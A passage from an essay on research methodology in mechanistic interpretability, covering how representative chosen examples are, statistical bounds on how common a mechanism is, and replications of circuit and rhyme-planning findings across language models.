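These results put earlier single cases in doubt. Rice and colleagues suspect that some of the reported dissociations would not be significant by current standards, because early studies often judged an ability intact from one or a few tests and did not directly test the difference between two abilities. An earlier series gives this some support. According to the review *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury*, six of 31 stroke patients chosen by the site of damage had a deficit in a single category, but only one, who had trouble with houses, showed a dissociation on a strict test.

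Rice and colleagues also think that words, objects and faces depend on a more widely shared system, spread across both sides of the brain, than the single cases suggested. Their data fit this view but don't prove it. Patients with deficits in all three categories typically had larger lesions, and a large stroke can also damage several separate systems that lie close together.

They still want to use single cases, arguing that dissociations "can provide uniquely powerful theoretical leverage", especially when researchers have replicated them and know where they fall in the distribution of patients. One of their examples is semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose the meanings of words. Most patients also become worse at reading irregular words aloud, but a few do not. A large series of patients showed that the two problems are strongly linked and that exceptions are rare.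 This led researchers to consider whether the exceptional patients had learned to read somewhat differently before they became ill, and others later tested this idea with brain imaging and magnetic stimulation.

The single cases were a fairly good guide to where the important damage lies, and a worse one to how often pure deficits occur. Robotham, Rice and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions*, compared the 64 patients' test scores with their brain scans. Poor word recognition went mainly with damage in a region on the left, and poor face recognition with damage in a region on the right, as the single cases had suggested. But damage to either side could impair recognition of any of the three categories.

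Neither team discusses language models, but interpretability researchers could use the same design. They would draw prompts from a stated population, by a rule that doesn't depend on how clear the resulting graphs look, and trace every prompt drawn. They could then say whether the Dallas prompt is typical of questions about capitals or one of the purest examples.

### Exploration and confirmation

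Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, gave similar advice before attribution graphs existed. They advised researchers to "question their 'wow'" and to show where an example lies in the distribution of whatever they are measuring. They complained that researchers too often assume, without checking, that individual examples are representative. People who inspect pictures can cherry-pick without meaning to, and a striking picture can make them feel that they understand something when they do not.

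Saliency maps are a cautionary example. They highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision, such as the ears of a cat. In 2018 researchers found that many methods for making them gave nearly the same result after everything the network had learned was scrambled. The maps were convincing largely because they traced the edges in the image, which people also find important. A single comparison with a scrambled network exposed this problem, which more maps from the trained network would not have done.

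Olah and Jermyn give the best defence of chosen examples in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that researchers in a young science, unlike those in a mature one, first have to find hypotheses worth testing, and an average over random cases may hide the pattern that would have suggested one. They also argue that some observations are too intricate to be noise. The cells Robert Hooke saw through his microscope in the seventeenth century were obviously real, and would have been even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

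This argument is convincing as evidence that a structure exists. But Hooke's drawing could not show what share of living things consist of cells, and hundreds of unreported specimens without cells would have mattered a great deal to that question. The argument also requires that the structure could not have come from anywhere else. Olah and Jermyn accept that saliency maps can fail this condition, because much of their structure comes from the image. A tidy diagram of the Dallas prompt has a similar weakness, since researchers pruned the graph and grouped its features by hand. The answer "Sacramento" is better evidence, because it came from the model.

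Lindsey and colleagues defend their approach on similar grounds. They wanted a tool that might surprise them, and they expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. They did not formally preregister their hypotheses (record them before seeing the results) or make a blinded comparison. They mention this when they ask whether anyone could have guessed the mechanisms in advance, and they call their own answer, that some were real surprises, "subjective". Researchers can't reasonably be asked to preregister a discovery they do not yet expect, but once they have a hypothesis, they can write down what it predicts for prompts they haven't examined.

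A good exploratory example therefore justifies testing a hypothesis properly, which requires other prompts. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that researchers whose claim falls short cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one. Sion did this for the first decoder. When the decoder missed its threshold, Sion reported the failure and labelled the follow-up experiments exploratory.

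*ObserverBench* (2026) keeps the two stages apart. The researchers wanted to know which attention heads help a Qwen model pick a value planted in the prompt over two distractors. Their first plan required the model to choose correctly on 95% of prompts. It did so on 92.97%, so they stopped before looking at any results about heads. For a second attempt, they defined in advance which prompts would be eligible, mainly those on which the model clearly preferred the right value. Of 3,072 new prompts, 2,612 were eligible. They then assigned 1,536 of these to separate sets for uses such as discovery, confirmation and final testing, following an arbitrary ordering unrelated to the model's scores.

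The researchers recorded their plan in a private log, which they acknowledge is not an independent preregistration. A fixed plan also does not make the eligible prompts typical. On the unfiltered prompts, the model gave the planted value only 24.45% of the time when it was free to produce any token. The researchers therefore limit their question to prompts on which the model can already tell the planted value from the distractors. This selection is legitimate because readers know the rule and the number of prompts excluded, and can see which population the result describes.

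## Repeating the finding on other prompts

The rule researchers use to draw prompts determines which population a result describes. How much they learn about that population depends on how many prompts they draw and how similar the prompts are.

Suppose they draw *n* prompts at random and find the mechanism on every one. If its prevalence is *p*, the chance of this happening is *p*^*n*. By the usual standard, they can reject any value of *p* that gives the result a chance below 5%. The 95% lower bound on prevalence is therefore the value at which *p*^*n* equals 0.05, which is

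0.05^(1/*n*).

One success on one prompt gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 5% on the share of prompts where the mechanism operates, so the result is compatible with a mechanism that operates on one prompt in 20. The bound rises to 37% with three successes out of three and to 74% with ten out of ten. Raising it to 95% takes 59 prompts without a failure.

### Allowing for false alarms

This bound assumes that researchers never find a mechanism that isn't there. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, offer a method that drops the assumption. They wrote it for psychology experiments in which researchers test each participant separately and want to know what share of the population would show the effect. Let *γ* be the share that would give a true positive result, and *α* the test's false alarm rate. A randomly chosen person then tests positive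 with probability

*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*α*.

If *k* out of *n* people test positive, and every prevalence seemed equally likely beforehand, the most probable value of *γ* is

(*k*/*n* − *α*) / (1 − *α*),

or zero if that is negative. With 24 positive results from 30 people and a false alarm rate of 5%, the estimate is 79%, and there is a 96% probability that the true figure lies between 61% and 91%.

The next table applies both approaches to prompts that all show the mechanism:

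| Prompts | Simple 95% bound | Same bound with 5% false alarms | Bayesian 95% bound with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| 3 | 37% | 34% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

With one prompt, a false alarm alone could explain the result, so the simple bound falls to zero. The Bayesian bound is higher, at 19%, because the method assumes that a prevalence of 90% is as likely as one of 10%. Anyone who doubts that assumption has little reason to rely on the 19%. With ten prompts, the assumption hardly affects the bound.

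The method estimates how many people would test positive, so it underestimates how common the effect is if the test misses some cases. But it can detect effects that an average hides. In one simulation by Ince and colleagues, effects in opposite directions cancel, so the population average is zero, but 32 of 50 people test positive, giving an estimated prevalence of 62%.

Ince and colleagues suggest using the method on other units, such as neurons, and *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* adds deep neural networks. Neither discusses prompts. The arithmetic would be the same for prompts, but researchers would first have to measure the false alarm rate of a method such as attribution graphs.

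### When 100 prompts count as two

All these bounds assume that the prompts are independent draws from the wider population of questions. Prompts that share a template violate this assumption, because the model may well handle them all in the same way.

Let *r* be the correlation between two prompts from the same template in whether the mechanism appears. If *r* is 0, sharing a template makes no difference. If *r* is 1, the mechanism appears on all of a template's prompts or on none, and the second prompt adds nothing to the first. Correlation makes the variance of an average over *n* prompts larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so survey statisticians divide by that factor to get an effective sample size:

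effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 100 prompts from one template and an *r* of 0.5, this is 100 / 50.5, or about two. Adding more cities to the same sentence would never help much, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. Adding templates does help. If *r* is 0.5 and the mechanism appears every time, the approximate bounds are:

| Design | Effective number of prompts | Lower bound on prevalence |
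|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 100 prompts | 2 | 22% |
| 10 templates, 10 prompts each | 18 | 85% |
| 100 templates, 1 prompt each | 100 | 97% |

This correction applies only to claims about prompts outside the template. If the claim is about the sentence "The capital of the state containing … is" with different cities filled in, 100 randomly chosen cities count as 100 examples. Researchers who use one template cannot estimate *r* from their results, because 100 successes would look the same whether the wording was irrelevant or happened to be the only one that works.

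### A hundred questions about capitals

Patel and colleagues tested 100 versions of the Dallas question, all from one template, on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Fifty prompts had a US state as the intermediate step, one for each state, and the other 50 each had a different country. Their automatic grouping produced a group of features for the state or country on 97 prompts, all but the three already mentioned.

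If the places were a random sample, 97 successes out of 100 would put the lower bound on prevalence at about 92%. The sample was not quite random, since each state got one place, such as Los Angeles for California or the Grand Canyon for Arizona, and a model might treat an obscure town differently. Still, the result makes it very unlikely that the Dallas sentence was an exception within its template. It is much weaker evidence about questions worded differently.

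False alarms are also possible. The language model that grouped the features was given the prompt and the studied model's three most likely answers, and its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Its instructions were to name groups only from the descriptions of their features, but it could have been biased toward labeling a mixed collection as Texas. A test could measure this by giving it the Dallas prompt with feature descriptions from an unrelated graph and counting how often it still reported a Texas group.

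A causal test makes it less likely that the groups were spurious. When Patel and colleagues suppressed the group for the state or country, the probability of the right answer fell, and when they doubled its activity, the probability rose. This happened both on prompts the model had answered correctly and on prompts it had got wrong. So an intermediate step can raise the probability of the right answer without raising it enough for the model to give that answer. Researchers who count the prompts on which a mechanism appears should therefore decide whether to include those where it had an effect but the model still answered wrongly.

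The count also depends on the units. When Patel and colleagues ran the same procedure on the model's neurons, it placed 22% of them in groups, compared with 60% of the features. On a question about Burlington, it found a group for Vermont among the features but not among the neurons.

Arithmetic gave a more extreme result. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by two parallel routes, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues applied their procedure to about 200 addition problems in Gemma. Of the 1,885 groups it produced, only 12 had names that referred to any step of arithmetic. Most were named after a digit or symbol in the question. Patel and colleagues attribute this to coarse labels, so the low count doesn't show that Gemma rarely does arithmetic. The groups also did well on automated quality tests, so a high score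 on those tests doesn't guarantee that the method can detect the mechanism of interest.

Their largest experiment was a search for promising examples, so it cannot show how common a finding is. They made graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages, chosen so that the model's top guess was right but not too confident. A language model scored each graph for features of interest, such as hidden intermediate concepts, and the researchers looked at the ten most promising graphs and present two of them. In one, the model adds "Fork" to a sentence about a highway that follows "the North", and features for rivers are active although the passage does not mention water. The model goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", which they take as a sign of planning. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features may only have helped the model produce "Fork".

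Nobody examined the other 990 graphs by hand, so cases like these two could be rare or common. Reviewing a random 50 would have helped show which. If none of the 50 showed a recognisable sign of planning, the upper bound on the share of graphs that did would be about 6%.

### Who gets the drink?

The capitals experiment varied the city and kept the wording. Researchers have varied the wording most thoroughly for indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. One example is the sentence about Mary and John, here worded "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The 2022 study that found backup heads in GPT-2 Small described a circuit for this task, and it has become a standard example in the field.

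The circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that is left. At the second "John", some attention heads detect directly that the name has occurred before. Others detect this indirectly, when one head copies the first "John" onto the word after it and a later head finds the copy there. A third group of heads carries this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-copying heads attend less to "John", so they attend to "Mary" instead and copy her name to the output.

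In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) noted that this procedure should fail if both names are repeated. They tested this by inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave", and in another version they added a second sentence about Mary. GPT-2 Small still favored "Mary". With one inserted sentence, it gave "Mary" a probability of about 89% relative to "John".

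They then ran the 2022 circuit on its own, with everything outside it held at average activity, on 200 sentences of each type. The figures are the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one:

| Sentence | Whole model | 2022 circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the full model on sentences that repeat both names, even though its method of discarding the repeated name should fail there. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes a connection from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from any other word. The test held everything outside the circuit at its average activity, which kept those heads from detecting the second "Mary", so the circuit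 discarded only "John". No number of original sentences would have exposed this, because discarding the only repeated name is correct in all of them.

When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all 26 original heads, with the same roles. The new circuits added only 10 or 20 connections, from the repeated "Mary", to the original 110. They scored 1.62 and 0.97, worse than the full model, which is more believable for an incomplete explanation.

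The components recurred on the new prompts, but the three-step description did not fully fit. It doesn't explain how the model selects which of two repeated names to discard. Word order seems to play a part. The model scored 2.83 when Mary came first in the sentence and 1.20 when John did, and one early head attended mainly to whichever name came first. A researcher who had only counted shared heads would have reported perfect generalization.

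### Three thousand sentences and no single circuit

The 2022 circuit and its successors are averages over many sentences. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence. They made 100 sentences for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, or 3,000 in all. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, they traced circuits for the sentences that each model answered correctly.

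Their method works backwards from the answer. For each attention head that contributed, it looks for a small set of signals from earlier components without which the head would have attended much less to the word in question. It then does the same for the heads that sent those signals. This takes one run of the model and no altered prompt. They compared circuits by their shared connections and the signal each connection carried, and grouped similar circuits into families.

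None of the models used the same circuit for every prompt in the task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits grouped by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, which is about the same size and has a similar design, name order hardly mattered and the circuits grouped by wording instead. Gemma's circuits grouped only weakly by either. The circuits for two Gemma sentences with the same wording differed about as much as those for two sentences picked at random.

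These results give some idea of *r*, the correlation within a template. In Pythia, sentences with the same wording tend to have similar circuits, so 100 of them provide much less information about other wordings than 100 varied sentences would. In GPT-2 Small, a researcher who varied the wording but always put the recipient first would miss one of the two main families. The factor that matters differs between models, so researchers cannot know in advance which features of a prompt are safe to hold constant.

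In both GPT-2 prompt families, the same name-copying head contributes much of the final step, but it receives quite different signals. When the recipient comes second, as in "John and Mary", earlier heads mark "Mary" as the second item in a pair. A later head writes a matching mark at the end of the sentence, and the name-copying head attends to the word where the marks match. When the recipient comes first, the marks are more general and relate to parallel positions in the sentence. These descriptions of the signals are less certain than the difference between them, because a language model wrote the descriptions and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed a test of whether their description fitted strongly activating text better than random text.

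Conversely, Franco and colleagues also found different heads carrying similar signals in the two families. Some families differ less than their separation suggests. When the researchers compared the most typical Pythia circuits for two wordings, one about working somewhere and one about commuting there, most of the strong matches were between the same heads processing different words.

This need not contradict the finding that GPT-2 reuses all of its heads. Nainani and colleagues compared whole heads, averaging over sentences, while Franco and colleagues compared the signals that pass between heads on each sentence. When Franco and colleagues ignored the signals and compared only components or connections, the families became harder to tell apart.

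### How much of the variation is noise?

Some differences between circuits come from the procedure for finding them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result, and ask how much it would change with a new sample.

They first calculated exactly how much each connection in GPT-2 Small mattered on each of a set of prompts about John and Mary. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. Measuring such a connection on one prompt would therefore typically give an error of about 50%, while averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the error to about 5%. When they used a popular method to estimate the effects instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

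Researchers turn such scores into a circuit by keeping the connections that score above some cut-off, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts, drawing with replacement from the same set, and searched for a circuit each time. They did this on three tasks, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Pairs of circuits from resampled data had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two circuits with seven connections each would have that overlap if they shared five.

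Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap, about 0.80, which seems to suggest that rewording a prompt matters less than drawing a new sample. The comparison is not quite fair, because only two of the three tasks had paraphrased prompts. On average, the circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. When circuits are that inaccurate, their instability may be due more to the search method than to the model.

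The choice of method mattered even more in some cases. On one task, changing two settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.09. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report how much their circuits change under resampling. A single worked example cannot be resampled, but researchers can do something similar by tracing several harmless variations of the prompt and reporting how much the diagrams differ.

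### Seventy-five circuits for one task

A model may have one mechanism even when researchers find different circuits for it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a task that leaves little room for different strategies. A model sees five unrelated words and a sixth, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. The researchers varied the input without changing the task by making five sets of prompts, four with words of different frequencies, from common to rare, and one with a natural mixture. With three samples from each set and five Pythia models, they obtained 75 circuits.

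Repeating the search on new prompts of the same kind changed the circuit far more than switching between common and rare words did. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three samples. Circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped slightly but reliably more than circuits for words of different frequency, for example 0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model. From the diagrams alone, the model would have seemed to use somewhat different mechanisms for common and rare words.

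The circuits were nevertheless nearly interchangeable. On average, a circuit from one sample was 99% to 102% as accurate on another sample of the same kind as on the sample it came from. Connections that appeared for only one set of prompts improved accuracy on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on that set. Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the model's internal state at the end of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt with words of a different frequency. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, practically as often as when both prompts had words of the same frequency.

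To check whether these tests could detect two mechanisms if a model had them, the researchers trained small networks on a task with two rules. One cue meant the network should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They kept the six networks that showed a double dissociation: disabling attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, and disabling MLP blocks did the opposite. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control makes the finding that the circuits are interchangeable much more convincing, but the two rules were very different, and the tests might have missed a subtler difference.

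The circuits were not fully interchangeable, either. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits from more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attributed this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the others. They did not see the same pattern in a second task, subject-verb agreement, where connections again transferred well.

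This result doesn't rule out the families that Franco and colleagues found, because the two studies looked at different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole components and left open whether the signals inside them differ. The GPT-2 families differ most clearly in those signals. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on sentences from another. Until someone does, we won't know how many of those families are separate mechanisms.

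### Can different parts be the same mechanism?

When a patient's reading moves to the right side of the brain, neuropsychologists judge whether the mechanism is the same by its steps, regardless of where in the brain they occur. By that standard, two prompts share a mechanism if the model computes the same intermediate results and uses them in the same way, even if different attention heads compute them.

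When mechanisms are identified by their parts, anyone can count the parts they share, but the count depends heavily on the kind of part chosen. Neurons and features recur on far fewer prompts than whole heads do. The result also depends on how the circuit is tested. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections common to all five sets of prompts in their largest model, accuracy was about 12%. When they kept every outgoing connection of the same components, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. The same evidence could therefore support the claim that one small circuit handles all the prompts or that it handles hardly any.

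A functional definition has to name intermediate results that researchers can look for and change, because a loose enough description will fit everything. "The model works out who receives the drink", for example, is true of every correct answer but doesn't explain how the model reached it. For the capital questions, a prompt could count as using the mechanism if features for the right state are active and replacing them with another state's features produces the other state's capital. The prevalence of the mechanism is then the share of prompts that pass both tests. Patel and colleagues suppressed and amplified the intermediate step, but a swap would be a more specific test.

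Swapping in features from a different prompt also tests whether the two prompts represent the state in a compatible way. The original swap between Dallas and Oakland tested this for one pair of sentences. Swapping features between differently worded questions would directly test whether the mechanism extends beyond the original prompt template.

How often a finding holds depends on how much detail its description includes, even when the tests are careful. In GPT-2 Small, "certain heads copy the recipient's name to the output" seems to hold for both name orders. "The model marks the recipient as the second item in a pair" can hold only when the recipient comes second, as it did in half of the 3,000 sentences. Neither description is wrong. The broader one may be enough to predict the model's answers, but a monitor built on the pair signal would not trigger when the recipient comes first.

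## Repeating the finding in other models

The circuits that work out who gets the drink vary with different properties of the sentence in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-160M. So a mechanism that researchers find in one model may be missing from another, even when both give the same right answer. The best-tested example is the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku's carrot couplet, which several groups have tried to reproduce in models whose weights anyone can download.

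### Four claims in one couplet

The "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break received their input from features for words that sound like the end of "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues also found that the "rabbit" features affected words before the rhyme. In "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", they promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison.

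They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This sample is better evidence about Haiku in general than one couplet is, but it only shows that the model will usually follow a plan someone gives it, which leaves open whether it usually makes one itself.

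The finding combines four claims:

1. Before the model begins the second line, it has information that affects how the line will end.
2. The model uses this information at the line break.
3. The information specifies a particular word, not just a sound.
4. It also influences the words in between.

A model might store the rhyme in advance but choose the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line. Researchers often call an early influence on the ending "forward planning" and an influence on the words before it "backward planning".

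### Replication without the original model

A direct replication repeats a study as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis in a different way. Only Anthropic can examine the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders cannot do a direct replication, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?*. They and other outside researchers have had to use a different model, and usually a different method too.

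This makes failures hard to interpret. A failed direct replication would cast doubt on the original result. If a different method finds no planning in a different model, the new model may not plan, or the method may have missed the plan. Haiku may plan in either case. A success with a different method can be more informative than a successful direct replication, because two different methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

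Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, followed Anthropic's procedure more closely than most but still had to change a lot. The study used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and publicly available features. Anthropic found its features by tracing back from a finished line, but Jacopin had no tool for doing this with the public features, so he selected features by the words they promote. Anthropic's paper also gives no figure for steering strength, so Jacopin tried eight strengths.

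The choice of injected feature can decide the result. In one small model, injecting one feature for a rhyme raised the word's probability to 3.5 times its normal level, while injecting another feature for the same rhyme raised it to 33,860 times. The larger multiple is less impressive than it sounds, because the word's probability was still below 1%.

A replication can also appear to succeed when it hasn't. An earlier study by Jacopin seemed to confirm Anthropic's result because steering worked at only one position in the text. That position was the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, where steering can directly promote the next word. In Haiku, the only effective position was the line break, several words before the rhyme. Jacopin now concludes that the earlier graph had the same shape as Anthropic's but did not show the same mechanism.

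### Changing the rhyme in advance

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight" rhymes, they subtracted its average activity at the ends of "-ing" lines from its average activity at the ends of "-ight" lines. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single position in a new first line and let the model write the second line.

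Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model tested. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present even in models with a billion parameters.

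However, a model that doesn't plan ahead could pass this test. Suppose it chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, using its earlier activity at "wing" to determine the sound. If researchers have altered that activity to resemble "light", the model will get the wrong sound.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe a mechanism much like this in the Qwen-3 family. Near the end of the second line, features for the end of a line of poetry become active. They make the model attend to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme sound forward. In a test using 985 first lines, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original sound and boosted features for another. The larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%.

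Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning because a representation in the first line causes the rhyme in the second. By that definition, almost any model that uses the first line to choose its rhyme would be planning, so their claim is much weaker than the one about Haiku.

### Present at the line break, but rarely used

Steering at the line break is a stricter test because the line break has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme has to come from earlier in the text. Maar and colleagues found that steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

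They also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not after the second, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at line breaks, which fits the failure of steering there.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what 14 models store at the line break with what those models use. The models came from three families and had up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from a model's activity, and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, the classifiers did clearly better with activity from the line break than from the first word of the new line. The difference was 38 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B.

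They then used activation patching to see whether this information mattered. They chose pairs of first lines ending in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "silent doom" and "silent dread", so that a patch would change the rhyme without changing the subject much. The next table shows how often the second line took on the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

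| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. So although a classifier can read the rhyme there in several large models, only Gemma 3 27B seems to make much use of it. The others may hold the information there simply because that position attends to the rhyming word.

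Patching a single layer of Gemma 3 27B redirected up to 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the 100 lines came from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. With so few pairs, even the interval is not very reliable, but the contrast with the other models is too large for the small sample to explain. Steering was tested on far more prompts and gave the same contrast between the largest models of the three families, redirecting 85% to 95% of lines in Gemma 3 27B.

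The patches also show how the information moves. In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word changes the rhyme and patching the line break does not. Around layer 30 of 62, this reverses. Ma and Rui traced most of the change to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Patching only that route redirected 57% of lines.

Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well, though, when Maar and colleagues stopped later words from attending to the line break. It also rhymed well when they blocked attention to only the last word, and it failed only when they blocked attention to both. This looks like another case in which disabling one part of a model understates what that part normally does.

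Jacopin ran a similar patching test on Gemma 2 2B, using poems that were identical up to the line break except for the word before it. Replacing all the activity at the line break moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without a patch, and the difference was not significant. The test could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. The test used no features, so a poor choice of features can't explain the result.

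Steering with features at the line break had a strong effect, but on the first word of the new line instead of the rhyme word. When Jacopin injected "around", the new line began with it in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original rhyme. Jacopin calls the findings "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", since Haiku is probably far larger than the models in the study.

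But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and the larger Llama 3.1 70B does not. Something about the models' design or training must also matter, and nobody has identified it yet.

### A sound, a word or a whole line

Haiku seemed to plan for a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards either "light" or "night". Because these words rhyme, changing only the sound would not be enough. On the one prompt they report, steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that planning for specific words becomes stronger in larger models.

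The test for backward planning removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For instance, the model would see only "And stood for years, enduring every", and the test was whether it still wrote "trick". All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Given lines written under steering, they produced the new rhyme at similar rates.

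This suggests that the models write towards their rhymes, but a model without a plan might produce the same pattern by ending its line as soon as a rhyming word fits. The preceding words would then suit the rhyme because of where the line stopped.

Hanna and Ameisen's test avoids some of this problem. They steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme and recorded the words leading up to it. Then they checked whether the steered model reached the new rhyme more easily after these words than after the original ones. Steering had changed the words, but the change made no clear difference. The models seem to plan the rhyme without doing much to prepare for it.

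The evidence for backward planning is better in Gemma 2 9B. In four couplets, Maar and colleagues looked at points where steering at the line break changed which words the model preferred next, such as "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". Two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the change. Both attend to the end of the first line, so in these examples the rhyme seems to influence the words before it.

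Models that do not plan whole lines may still plan a word or two ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 14B the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" helped it choose "an" instead of "a". Smaller models often got the article wrong, but those with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved when the researchers boosted the same kind of features.

Only one of the follow-ups reports a result for the original carrot prompt. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt to an instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early removed that word and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. No group of features met this standard. Features for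 "habit" mattered only immediately before the word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

One poem is weak evidence that Gemma improvises its rhymes. Anthropic's method found planned words in only about half of Haiku's poems. If Gemma planned as often and the new method were equally sensitive, it would find nothing in about half of Gemma's poems. The null result would therefore favour improvisation by only about two to one. Jacopin's patching experiment on the base version of the same model makes it much less likely that the model stores a rhyme at the line break.

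The poem also does not show that Gemma 2 2B never plans. Nainani and colleagues applied the same definition to 60 programming tasks that the model had solved. They could classify 24 of them, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one task, the model wrote a comma because it was about to add an instruction to sort by item 1. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead.

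### Verdicts that conflict less than they seem to

"Universal" and "one model in 14" seem to conflict because they describe the results of different tests. The first refers to steering at the last word or the line break, whichever works better, and the second to patching at the line break alone. On the models both groups tested, their results at the line break largely agree.

| Study | What counts as planning | Where the researchers intervened | Conclusion |
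|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | An early feature for a later word that also affects the words between | Any earlier position | Gemma 2 2B improvised the couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | An early influence on the rhyme and on the words leading up to it | Last word or line break | All 23 models plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The same two influences, but the words between must prepare for the ending | End of the first line | Qwen-3 models plan forward, with little backward planning |
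| Ma and Rui | Information that changes the rhyme from the line break | Last word and line break, separately | Only Gemma 3 27B does this |
| Jacopin | A plan at the line break that changes the rhyme | Every position, then the line break | Not found in models up to 2.6 billion parameters |

The best-supported claim is that information in the first line affects the second line's rhyme and can be changed in advance. This holds in nearly every open model that rhymes well. The claim that models use this information at the line break holds in two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Both seem to store something more like a sound there than a chosen word. So far, no open model has clearly shown everything that Lindsey and colleagues reported.

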